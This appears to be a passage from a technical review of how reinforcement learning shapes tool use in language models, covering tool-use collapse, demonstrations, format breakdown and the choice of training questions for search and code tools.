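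Filtering may instead have improved the calls that remained. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol judge a sample of rollouts on two sets of mathematics questions with images. It judged that the trained model interpreted and used Python's output correctly 71% and 84% of the time with the smallest filtered set, compared with 42% and 59% with the full set. It considered the model's decision whether to make a first call justified more often with the full set on one question set and with the filtered set on the other.

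Hu and colleagues also report that access to tools raised the filtered model's accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered the other model's by 2.7. Tool calls can't account for all of this. On ChartQA, which has 2,500 questions about charts, the filtered model called a tool on 0.6% of the questions, or about 15, but answered 25 more correctly with tools on, a gain of 1.0 point. At least 10 of these must have another cause, such as the change in prompt or chance variation between the two tests. The other model called a tool on about 55 questions and answered 52 fewer correctly with tools on, so tool calls could explain the drop only if nearly every one turned a right answer into a wrong one. Ma and colleagues found with a zoom tool that describing a tool in the prompt can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't call it.

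### Why the two results seem to disagree

In ASTER, demonstrations with at least nine tool calls led to lasting tool use, whereas demonstrations with at least four led to a collapse in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differ enough that the results could both be right.

| | ASTER | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 billion weights, trained for long reasoning in text | 7 billion weights, reads images |
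| Tools | Python | Zoom and Python |
| Demonstrations with many calls | 4,000, each with at least nine | 1,500, with 5.0 on average |
| Demonstrations without a tool | None in this set | 500 |
| Limits during reinforcement learning | 50 calls, 18,000 then 32,000 tokens | 8 calls, 8,192 tokens |
| Length of reinforcement learning | Several passes over 17,000 problems | One pass over 16,384 questions, two in the longer run |

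Hu and colleagues point to the token budget. They held the total length of the demonstrations constant, so more calls meant less reasoning before each one. Zhang and colleagues did not hold length constant, and their long solutions may have included plenty of reasoning around every call.

Demonstrations without a tool could matter just as much. They made up a quarter of Hu and colleagues' set, and the model began reinforcement learning by calling a tool on about half of the questions, the rate at which the selection equation gives the fastest change. A model that has seen only tool-using solutions may start close to 100%. At 99%, only 8% of groups of eight contain a direct answer, so GRPO can rarely compare direct answers with tool-using ones. With a constant gap of −0.15, the initiation rate would take about 50 units of time to fall from 99% to 5%, compared with 20 units from 50%. The model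 would therefore have much longer to improve its tool use before direct answers could take over.

The limits may also have penalised long solutions in one experiment and not in the other. Hu and colleagues allowed eight calls, so a solution with nine would not have fit. Their model averaged 5.6 calls after the cold start, so some of its rollouts may have run out of calls or tokens before reaching an answer. The tools also differ. A long calculation can pass results from one piece of code to the next, whereas a fifth crop of the same picture may add little.

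Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the collapse got worse when Hu and colleagues doubled the number of updates. The studies may disagree partly because of what they measured, since Zhang and colleagues discuss the average number of calls, not the initiation rate. The two studies agree on call depth, since the few rollouts that still called a tool in Hu and colleagues' collapsed model made more than six calls each.

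An experiment to settle the question would use one base model and vary the number of calls and the reasoning before each call separately, letting the total length grow where necessary. It would run each combination with and without tool-free demonstrations, under both a tight and a generous limit, and record the initiation rate and the accuracy of rollouts with and without tool calls. A simpler first step would be to remove the 500 tool-free solutions from Hu and colleagues' set with four or more calls and repeat the training. If tool use then survived, the low starting rate of tool use would be the likely cause of the original collapse. If it still collapsed, the next step would be to change the limit on calls and tokens.

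### When the format of the call breaks down

Demonstrations can also prevent a different failure, in which the model loses the ability to write a valid call. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* trained two small models on tasks such as booking a flight and then posting a message about it. A model earned a reward only if it made the necessary calls and left the simulated accounts in the right state, so it couldn't succeed by answering from memory.

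The researchers sorted the smaller model's outputs during reinforcement learning. At first the model wrote valid tool calls and ordinary replies. Later, stray call markers appeared in its replies, and eventually most outputs were just the marker that opens a call followed by the marker that ends the turn. The reward dropped to almost nothing, unlike in the collapses that the selection equation describes.

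The next table gives accuracy at the end of training for several ways of adding supervised data.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| A correct solution added to each group | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning alternating with supervised training on failed questions | 20.0% | 23.3% |
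| The same, plus written reviews of the model's rollouts | 25.8% | 19.5% |

A supervised example shows the correct token at each position. After the marker that opens a tool call, for instance, the model must write a function name and its inputs, then close the call. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so it can't correct a single misplaced marker. Alternating supervised training with reinforcement learning repeats the correction before formatting errors can spread. It also gives the model something to learn from when every rollout on a question fails.

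A cold start protected one of the two models but not Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers attribute the failure to a format mismatch. During reinforcement learning, the model's prompt included an empty reasoning block, which the demonstrations lacked.

Supervised training can also tie a model too closely to one format. With the familiar call format, the version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had crashed during reinforcement learning scored 0.0%, and the version with only a cold start scored 24.1%. On a second set of tasks with an unfamiliar call format, the crashed version scored 24.8%, close to the original model's 26.0%, and the cold-started version scored 0.0%. The crash had therefore hidden the model's skill without destroying it, while the cold start had made the skill depend on the format of the demonstrations.

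### Putting the demonstrations in the prompt

A developer can also show the model examples without training on them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes putting three solved questions into the prompt, each with reasoning, searches, results and an answer. A language model can often imitate such examples without further training, so its early rollouts contain valid searches, and reinforcement learning can strengthen the searches that lead to correct answers. After some training, the researchers reduced the number of examples to two and then to none, so the model had to search without them.

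Putting demonstrations in the prompt and removing them as training proceeds takes only three examples, while a cold start often uses thousands. The examples make the prompts longer in the early stages, but the finished model doesn't need them. The number of valid searches rose in the last stage, when the examples were gone, so the model had evidently learned to search without them.

The reward may have helped to maintain that habit. It weighted the answer at 0.8 and the format at 0.2, and the format score lost 0.1 if the model didn't search. A correct answer therefore earned 1.00 with a search and 0.98 without one. GRPO magnifies this difference in groups where every answer is correct, as it does with any small bonus. The method combines demonstrations with an incentive to search at least once, and Ye and colleagues report no run with the same reward and no demonstrations.

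Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.1% on five question sets, compared with 38.2% for Search-R1. Different search engines may account for some of the difference. The paper mentions both live Google results and BM25, and several of its comparison scores are identical to those Jin and colleagues published for models searching an old copy of Wikipedia. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 40.2%, compared with 37.3% for a cold-start method of the same size. Using Python for mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 64.1% of the AIME 2024 problems. The paper lists 67.0% for ReTool, the figure Feng and colleagues reported for a 32-billion-parameter model.

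The schedule for withdrawing examples seems to matter a great deal. When Ye and colleagues added a stage with one example between the stages with two and none, accuracy on TriviaQA dropped from 75.4% to 20.8%. They suggest that the extra stage taught the model to stop searching too early, since over 80% of its rollouts ended within two searches. Stopping early can't fully explain the drop, because the untrained model scores 40.8% without searching at all. Something else seems to have gone wrong in the run, and repeating both schedules with several seeds would show whether the extra stage caused the drop.

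## Training questions that cannot be answered from memory

A developer can also leave the reward and the starting model as they are and change the training questions, so that answering from memory usually fails. In this invented example, search does slightly worse than memory on familiar questions and far better on unfamiliar ones:

| | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 70% | 65% |
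| Unfamiliar questions | 5% | 60% |

Suppose again that the model applies one habit to all questions, and that a share u of the training set is unfamiliar. Its average accuracy is then

from memory: 0.70 − 0.65u

with search: 0.65 − 0.05u

Memory wins until u exceeds 0.05 / 0.60, or 8.3%.

| Share of unfamiliar questions | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.75% | 64.75% |
| 20% | 57% | 64% |
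| 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

If 5% of the training questions are unfamiliar, answering from memory scores 2 points higher than searching, so a reward for the answer alone pushes the model towards answering directly. If users then ask familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often, a model that always answers from memory gets 37.5% right, while one that always searches gets 62.5%. Raising the unfamiliar share of training questions to 20% makes the same reward favour searching, with no separate reward for using the tool. A model that could tell the two kinds of question apart, and searched only for the unfamiliar ones, would get 65% right on the even mix.

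### Discarding questions the model already knows

The simplest way to raise the share of unfamiliar questions is to remove familiar ones. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepResearcher* for a 7-billion-weight model that learned to search the live web. They sampled ten closed-book answers to each candidate question and discarded the question if any contained the reference answer. They kept 80,000 questions, three quarters of them multi-hop.

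If the model answers a question correctly from memory 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten samples is right is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The next table compares this rule with the eight-sample rule used in *Rufus-Air* and a more lenient rule, shown in the last column.

| Closed-book success rate on a question | Discarded if any of 10 is right | If any of 8 is right | If at least 2 of 10 are right |
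|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 83% | 62% |
| 5% | 40% | 34% | 9% |
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 0.4% |

The strict rule is good at catching half-remembered facts, but it also discards many questions that the model answered correctly by luck. Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar, as in the example, and every question has the success rate of its type. Ten samples would remove practically all 950 familiar questions and 20 of the 50 unfamiliar ones. The remaining 30 strongly favour search, but they are only 3% of the original set.

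Questions that a model can answer by lucky guessing are sometimes worth removing. A random guess between two people is right at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time, so the filter should remove nearly all the two-way comparisons in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

Zheng and colleagues' model made more tool calls as training went on, at every level of difficulty. On questions that require four facts, the number was still rising after 34 updates. The reward was the F1 score with a penalty for bad formatting and no term for searching. The selection equation predicts this increase when direct answers mostly fail, but the researchers did not train a model on the unfiltered questions, so how much the filter contributed is unknown.

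*Rufus-Air* filters its questions twice. The check with tools disabled removes about a quarter of them. A second pass keeps those with one to three correct rollouts, which are hard but solvable, and leaves about 2,200 questions. The recipe also sets a minimum of two tool calls, so it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering either.

### Hiding names and combining pages

Other developers write new questions. WebPuzzle, the training set that Shi and colleagues built for DeepDiver, has about 24,000 questions in Chinese, drawn from Wikipedia and from web pages that a commercial assistant had retrieved for its users. A language model wrote two kinds of question:

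- Cross-page questions combine facts from several web pages. One asks what an adult 125 cm tall would pay for a Halloween night ticket at a Shenzhen theme park on 31 October 2024.
- Riddles describe something without naming it. One describes a Chinese social media app whose new users called themselves "refugees" after a US ban, and the answer is Rednote.

The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, try each question four times with a search engine, and used the results to choose a training mix.

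| Correct answers out of four | Label | Full set | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Easy | 8,119 | 200 |
| 2 or 3 | Medium | 5,407 | 3,400 |
| 1 | Hard | 2,813 | 2,400 |
| 0 | Outlier | 7,345 | 1,000 |

Of the 7,000 questions used, 2,000 went into a cold start and 5,000 into reinforcement learning. The labels measure how hard a question is with search, not whether the model knows the answer. For that, the closed-book scores on the test questions are more informative:

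| Accuracy without search | WebPuzzle | Chinese SimpleQA | FRAMES | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 28.4% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.7% | 74.6% | 63.8% | 73.2% |

WebPuzzle depends less on memory than the other three sets, which use short factual or multi-hop questions. But DeepSeek-R1 answered a third of its questions without searching, so the same questions would put less pressure on a large model to search than on a small one.

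Reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's accuracy on WebPuzzle from 27.9% to 37.6% and its search rounds per question from 1.85 to 2.51. The reward included the bonus for necessary searches, and Shi and colleagues did not train a comparison model on Wikipedia questions with the same method.

On an English translation of the test, the finished DeepDiver model averaged 26.1%, against 13.7% for R1-Searcher (Song and colleagues) and 15.0% for DeepResearcher (Zheng and colleagues). These scores are averages over three automatic judges, one from each project, and the results varied widely by judge. DeepDiver's lead over DeepResearcher was 15.6 points with DeepDiver's own judge and 17.1 with DeepResearcher's, but only 0.5 with R1-Searcher's.

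In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of searches a question needs depends on the easiest set of clues that identifies the answer. If one searchable clue fits only the right answer, a single search can be enough, even if the question is long and contains many other clues.

They tested several open question sets with the same search agent. On one of them, OpenSeeker, successful rollouts averaged 50.2 searches, yet the answer first appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds. In 20% of these rollouts, the model named the answer before any search result contained it. A high call count therefore doesn't prove that a question can't be answered from memory.

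Deng and colleagues try to close four kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| The model already knows the subject | Choose obscure subjects, preferably without an English Wikipedia page |
| One page confirms several clues | Take the facts from different kinds of source |
| One clue is enough | Use clues that are vague alone and identify the answer only together |
| A name or number can go straight into a search box | Withhold names and blur values, so that 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century" |

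A strong search agent then attempts each draft, and the researchers revise questions that it solves too easily or not at all. If blurring leaves a question with several valid answers, they restore some detail.

A 35-billion-parameter model's average score on four search benchmarks rose from 67.8% to 82.0% after training on solutions to these questions. The model learned by imitating a stronger model, without reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether such questions prevent tool-use collapse.

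### Tasks that need a particular tool

The same idea works for tools other than search. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent with a search engine, a text browser and a code tool. For some of its training tasks, working without a specific tool is impossible or much less efficient. A separate check removes questions the model solves too easily.

A task that is impossible without a tool sets D to zero, as a minimum-call rule does. The task also requires the model to use the tool's output, whereas a model can satisfy the rule with calls whose output it ignores. Tasks that are only slower without the tool give weaker protection, since a model may learn to do them without it.

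Moonshot AI trained the agent with an outcome reward that also favours short solutions. In a correct rollout of T steps, step i receives

r × γ^(T − i)

where r is the reward for the answer and γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.95 (an invented value), the opening step of a 10-step solution receives 0.63 and that of a 20-step solution 0.38. The finished agent nevertheless takes 23 reasoning steps per task on average. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. The company shows how often the agent called its tools only in a chart, and reports no run on ordinary questions for comparison.

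### New facts and invented facts

The survey by Li and colleagues describes training sets built from news stories and research papers too recent for the model to remember, with each question requiring several of these sources. Recency alone may not be enough, because developers keep updating their models and news of famous events spreads quickly. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore excludes widely reported events from its test. Reviewers then looked for older pages with the same information and discarded a question if those pages could replace all its recent evidence.

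Answers based on new facts are also harder to keep correct. LiveBrowseComp excludes figures that were still changing, such as box-office totals. Zheng and colleagues removed all time-sensitive questions, such as who currently runs Apple, from their training set. This keeps the reward reliable but removes some of the questions on which memory is most likely to be out of date. Including a fixed date in the question, as in the theme-park example, keeps the answer stable, provided the page stays online.

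Invented facts avoid both problems. In *GSM-Agent* (2025), the model gets a mathematics word problem without the facts needed to solve it and has to find them with a search tool that returns up to five at a time. A developer can generate new names and numbers whenever the model has learned the old ones. GSM-Agent is a test environment, though. A small store of clean facts also gives no practice with misleading pages or unreliable sources, so a model trained only there might learn to search often but still search the web badly.

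### Difficult is not the same as unknown

Song and colleagues tested the effect of question difficulty directly. They had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions with a search engine, and counted how many rollouts it needed to get each one right. They classed questions that took 10 to 20 rollouts as medium and those that took more than 20 as difficult. Of the 8,148 questions in their main training set, 4,500 were difficult. They then replaced the difficult questions with medium ones and trained again with the same settings.

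The model trained with difficult questions made more retrievals and wrote longer responses, although the paper shows this only as curves. Its scores, by cover exact match, were slightly higher:

| Training questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium only | 61.8% | 63.6% | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| Medium and difficult | 65.4% | 64.2% | 52.8% | 60.8% |

The average gain is 2.0 points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 3.4%. However, the paper may have swapped the two models' scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA, because everywhere else it gives the main model 63.6%, the figure that appears here for the other model. If so, the average gain is about 1.5 points. On Bamboogle, the difference is two questions out of 125. With one run for each set, the results suggest more retrieval but are only weak evidence of better answers.

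The experiment also doesn't test whether training on questions the model can't answer from memory encourages searching, because Song and colleagues measured difficulty with the search engine on. A question can be difficult because the collection lacks the right page, the reasoning is long or the reference answer is oddly worded. A model may not know an obscure singer's birthplace but be able to find it with one search. Selecting for difficulty would discard that question, although it is a good example of when to search.

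A model may be able to answer a difficult question from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without tools on four demanding benchmarks. On average, they answered 38.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. A developer who wants questions that require search therefore has to measure how often models answer them correctly without tools, as well as how difficult they are.

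### Ordering questions by what they can teach

Questions on which every rollout fails are useless to GRPO even if they require the tool, so Zhang and colleagues tested the model on each question before training and removed those it always or never solved. But four failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve a question. A model that solves a question 10% of the time will still fail four attempts in a row 66% of the time.

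Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, used success rates to decide when to train on each question. They taught models to use Python on 107 kinds of reasoning and planning task, such as finding the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. After a cold start, they collected 20 answers to each question, five from each of four strategies: text only, code only, a free choice, and a free choice with guidance from a second copy of the model. If p is the share of correct answers, the question's improvement potential is

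Π = 4p(1 − p)

A question's potential is highest, at 1, when half the answers are right, and zero when all or none are. The researchers sorted the questions by potential into four equal groups, trained for 150 steps on the group with the highest potential, and then added the next group at each stage.

They justify the formula by showing that the expected size of the reward differences in a group is proportional to p(1 − p). Their derivation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives mixed groups similar weight however lopsided they are. With the division, p matters mainly because it determines how often a group is mixed at all. For their groups of five:

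| Success rate p | Improvement potential | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 94% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 41% |
| 2% | 0.08 | 10% |

Either way, questions with very low or very high success rates waste most of their rollouts. The test results, averaged over 37 other kinds of task, favour the staged order at every model size:

| Training | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion |
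|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 48.0% | 57.0% | 60.1% |
| Then GRPO, all questions mixed | 51.5% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| Then GRPO, staged by difficulty | 53.4% | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| Then GRPO, staged by potential | 58.0% | 66.6% | 72.4% |

Most of the improvement came in the first two stages, and the questions with the lowest potential added little. Re-sorting the questions before each stage sped up learning but led to similar final accuracy. A second full round of training, with fresh estimates of potential, did not improve the test score.

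This is good evidence that the order of questions affects what a model learns, but weaker evidence about tool avoidance. Chen and colleagues don't report how the tool initiation rate changed during training, and the potential score combines results from all four strategies. A question gets the top score when half the answers are right, whether code made the difference or every strategy succeeded half the time. Comparing success rates with and without code would identify the questions from which a model learns when to use code.

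### Filters that age and models that search too much

A closed-book filter goes out of date as the model learns, as do the labels that Tang and colleagues refresh with paired rollouts. A question set also goes out of date when newer models appear. Rednote's surge in popularity made news in January 2025, so the WebPuzzle riddle about it is probably easy for a model trained on later text. Shi and colleagues expect newer models to have learned much of WebPuzzle's source material in training.

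Testing 80,000 questions with ten closed-book answers each takes 800,000 rollouts every time, although the rollouts are short and need no search engine. To use less compute, a developer could test a random sample at regular intervals and filter the whole set again only when closed-book accuracy has risen noticeably.

Removing every familiar question risks teaching the model to search too often, because a model that never benefits from answering directly has no reason to learn when it can. Lin and colleagues found a model that searched on every question even though its training questions had not been filtered this way. DeepDiver made 10.4 search queries per question on HotpotQA and averaged 58.4%, while the R1-Searcher model made 2.3 and averaged 57.9%. Shi and colleagues, who built DeepDiver, acknowledge that it searches too much on simple tasks.

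Some developers therefore add familiar questions back. *SEM* (2025) mixes MuSiQue, which mostly asks for facts the model lacks, with MMLU, exam questions that models can usually answer from memory. Li and colleagues describe a similar mix in their method, IKEA. Both methods also reward the model for answering correctly with fewer searches. Without such a reward, familiar questions may do little to discourage searching if the model answers them correctly whether or not it searches.

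Another weakness of the mix in *SEM* is that MMLU questions are multiple-choice and MuSiQue questions are not, so a model could learn to decide whether to search based on a question's format instead of what it knows. A safer mix would take both the questions the model can answer from memory and those it can't from the same source, such as birthplaces of famous and obscure singers, and sort them by the model's closed-book accuracy.
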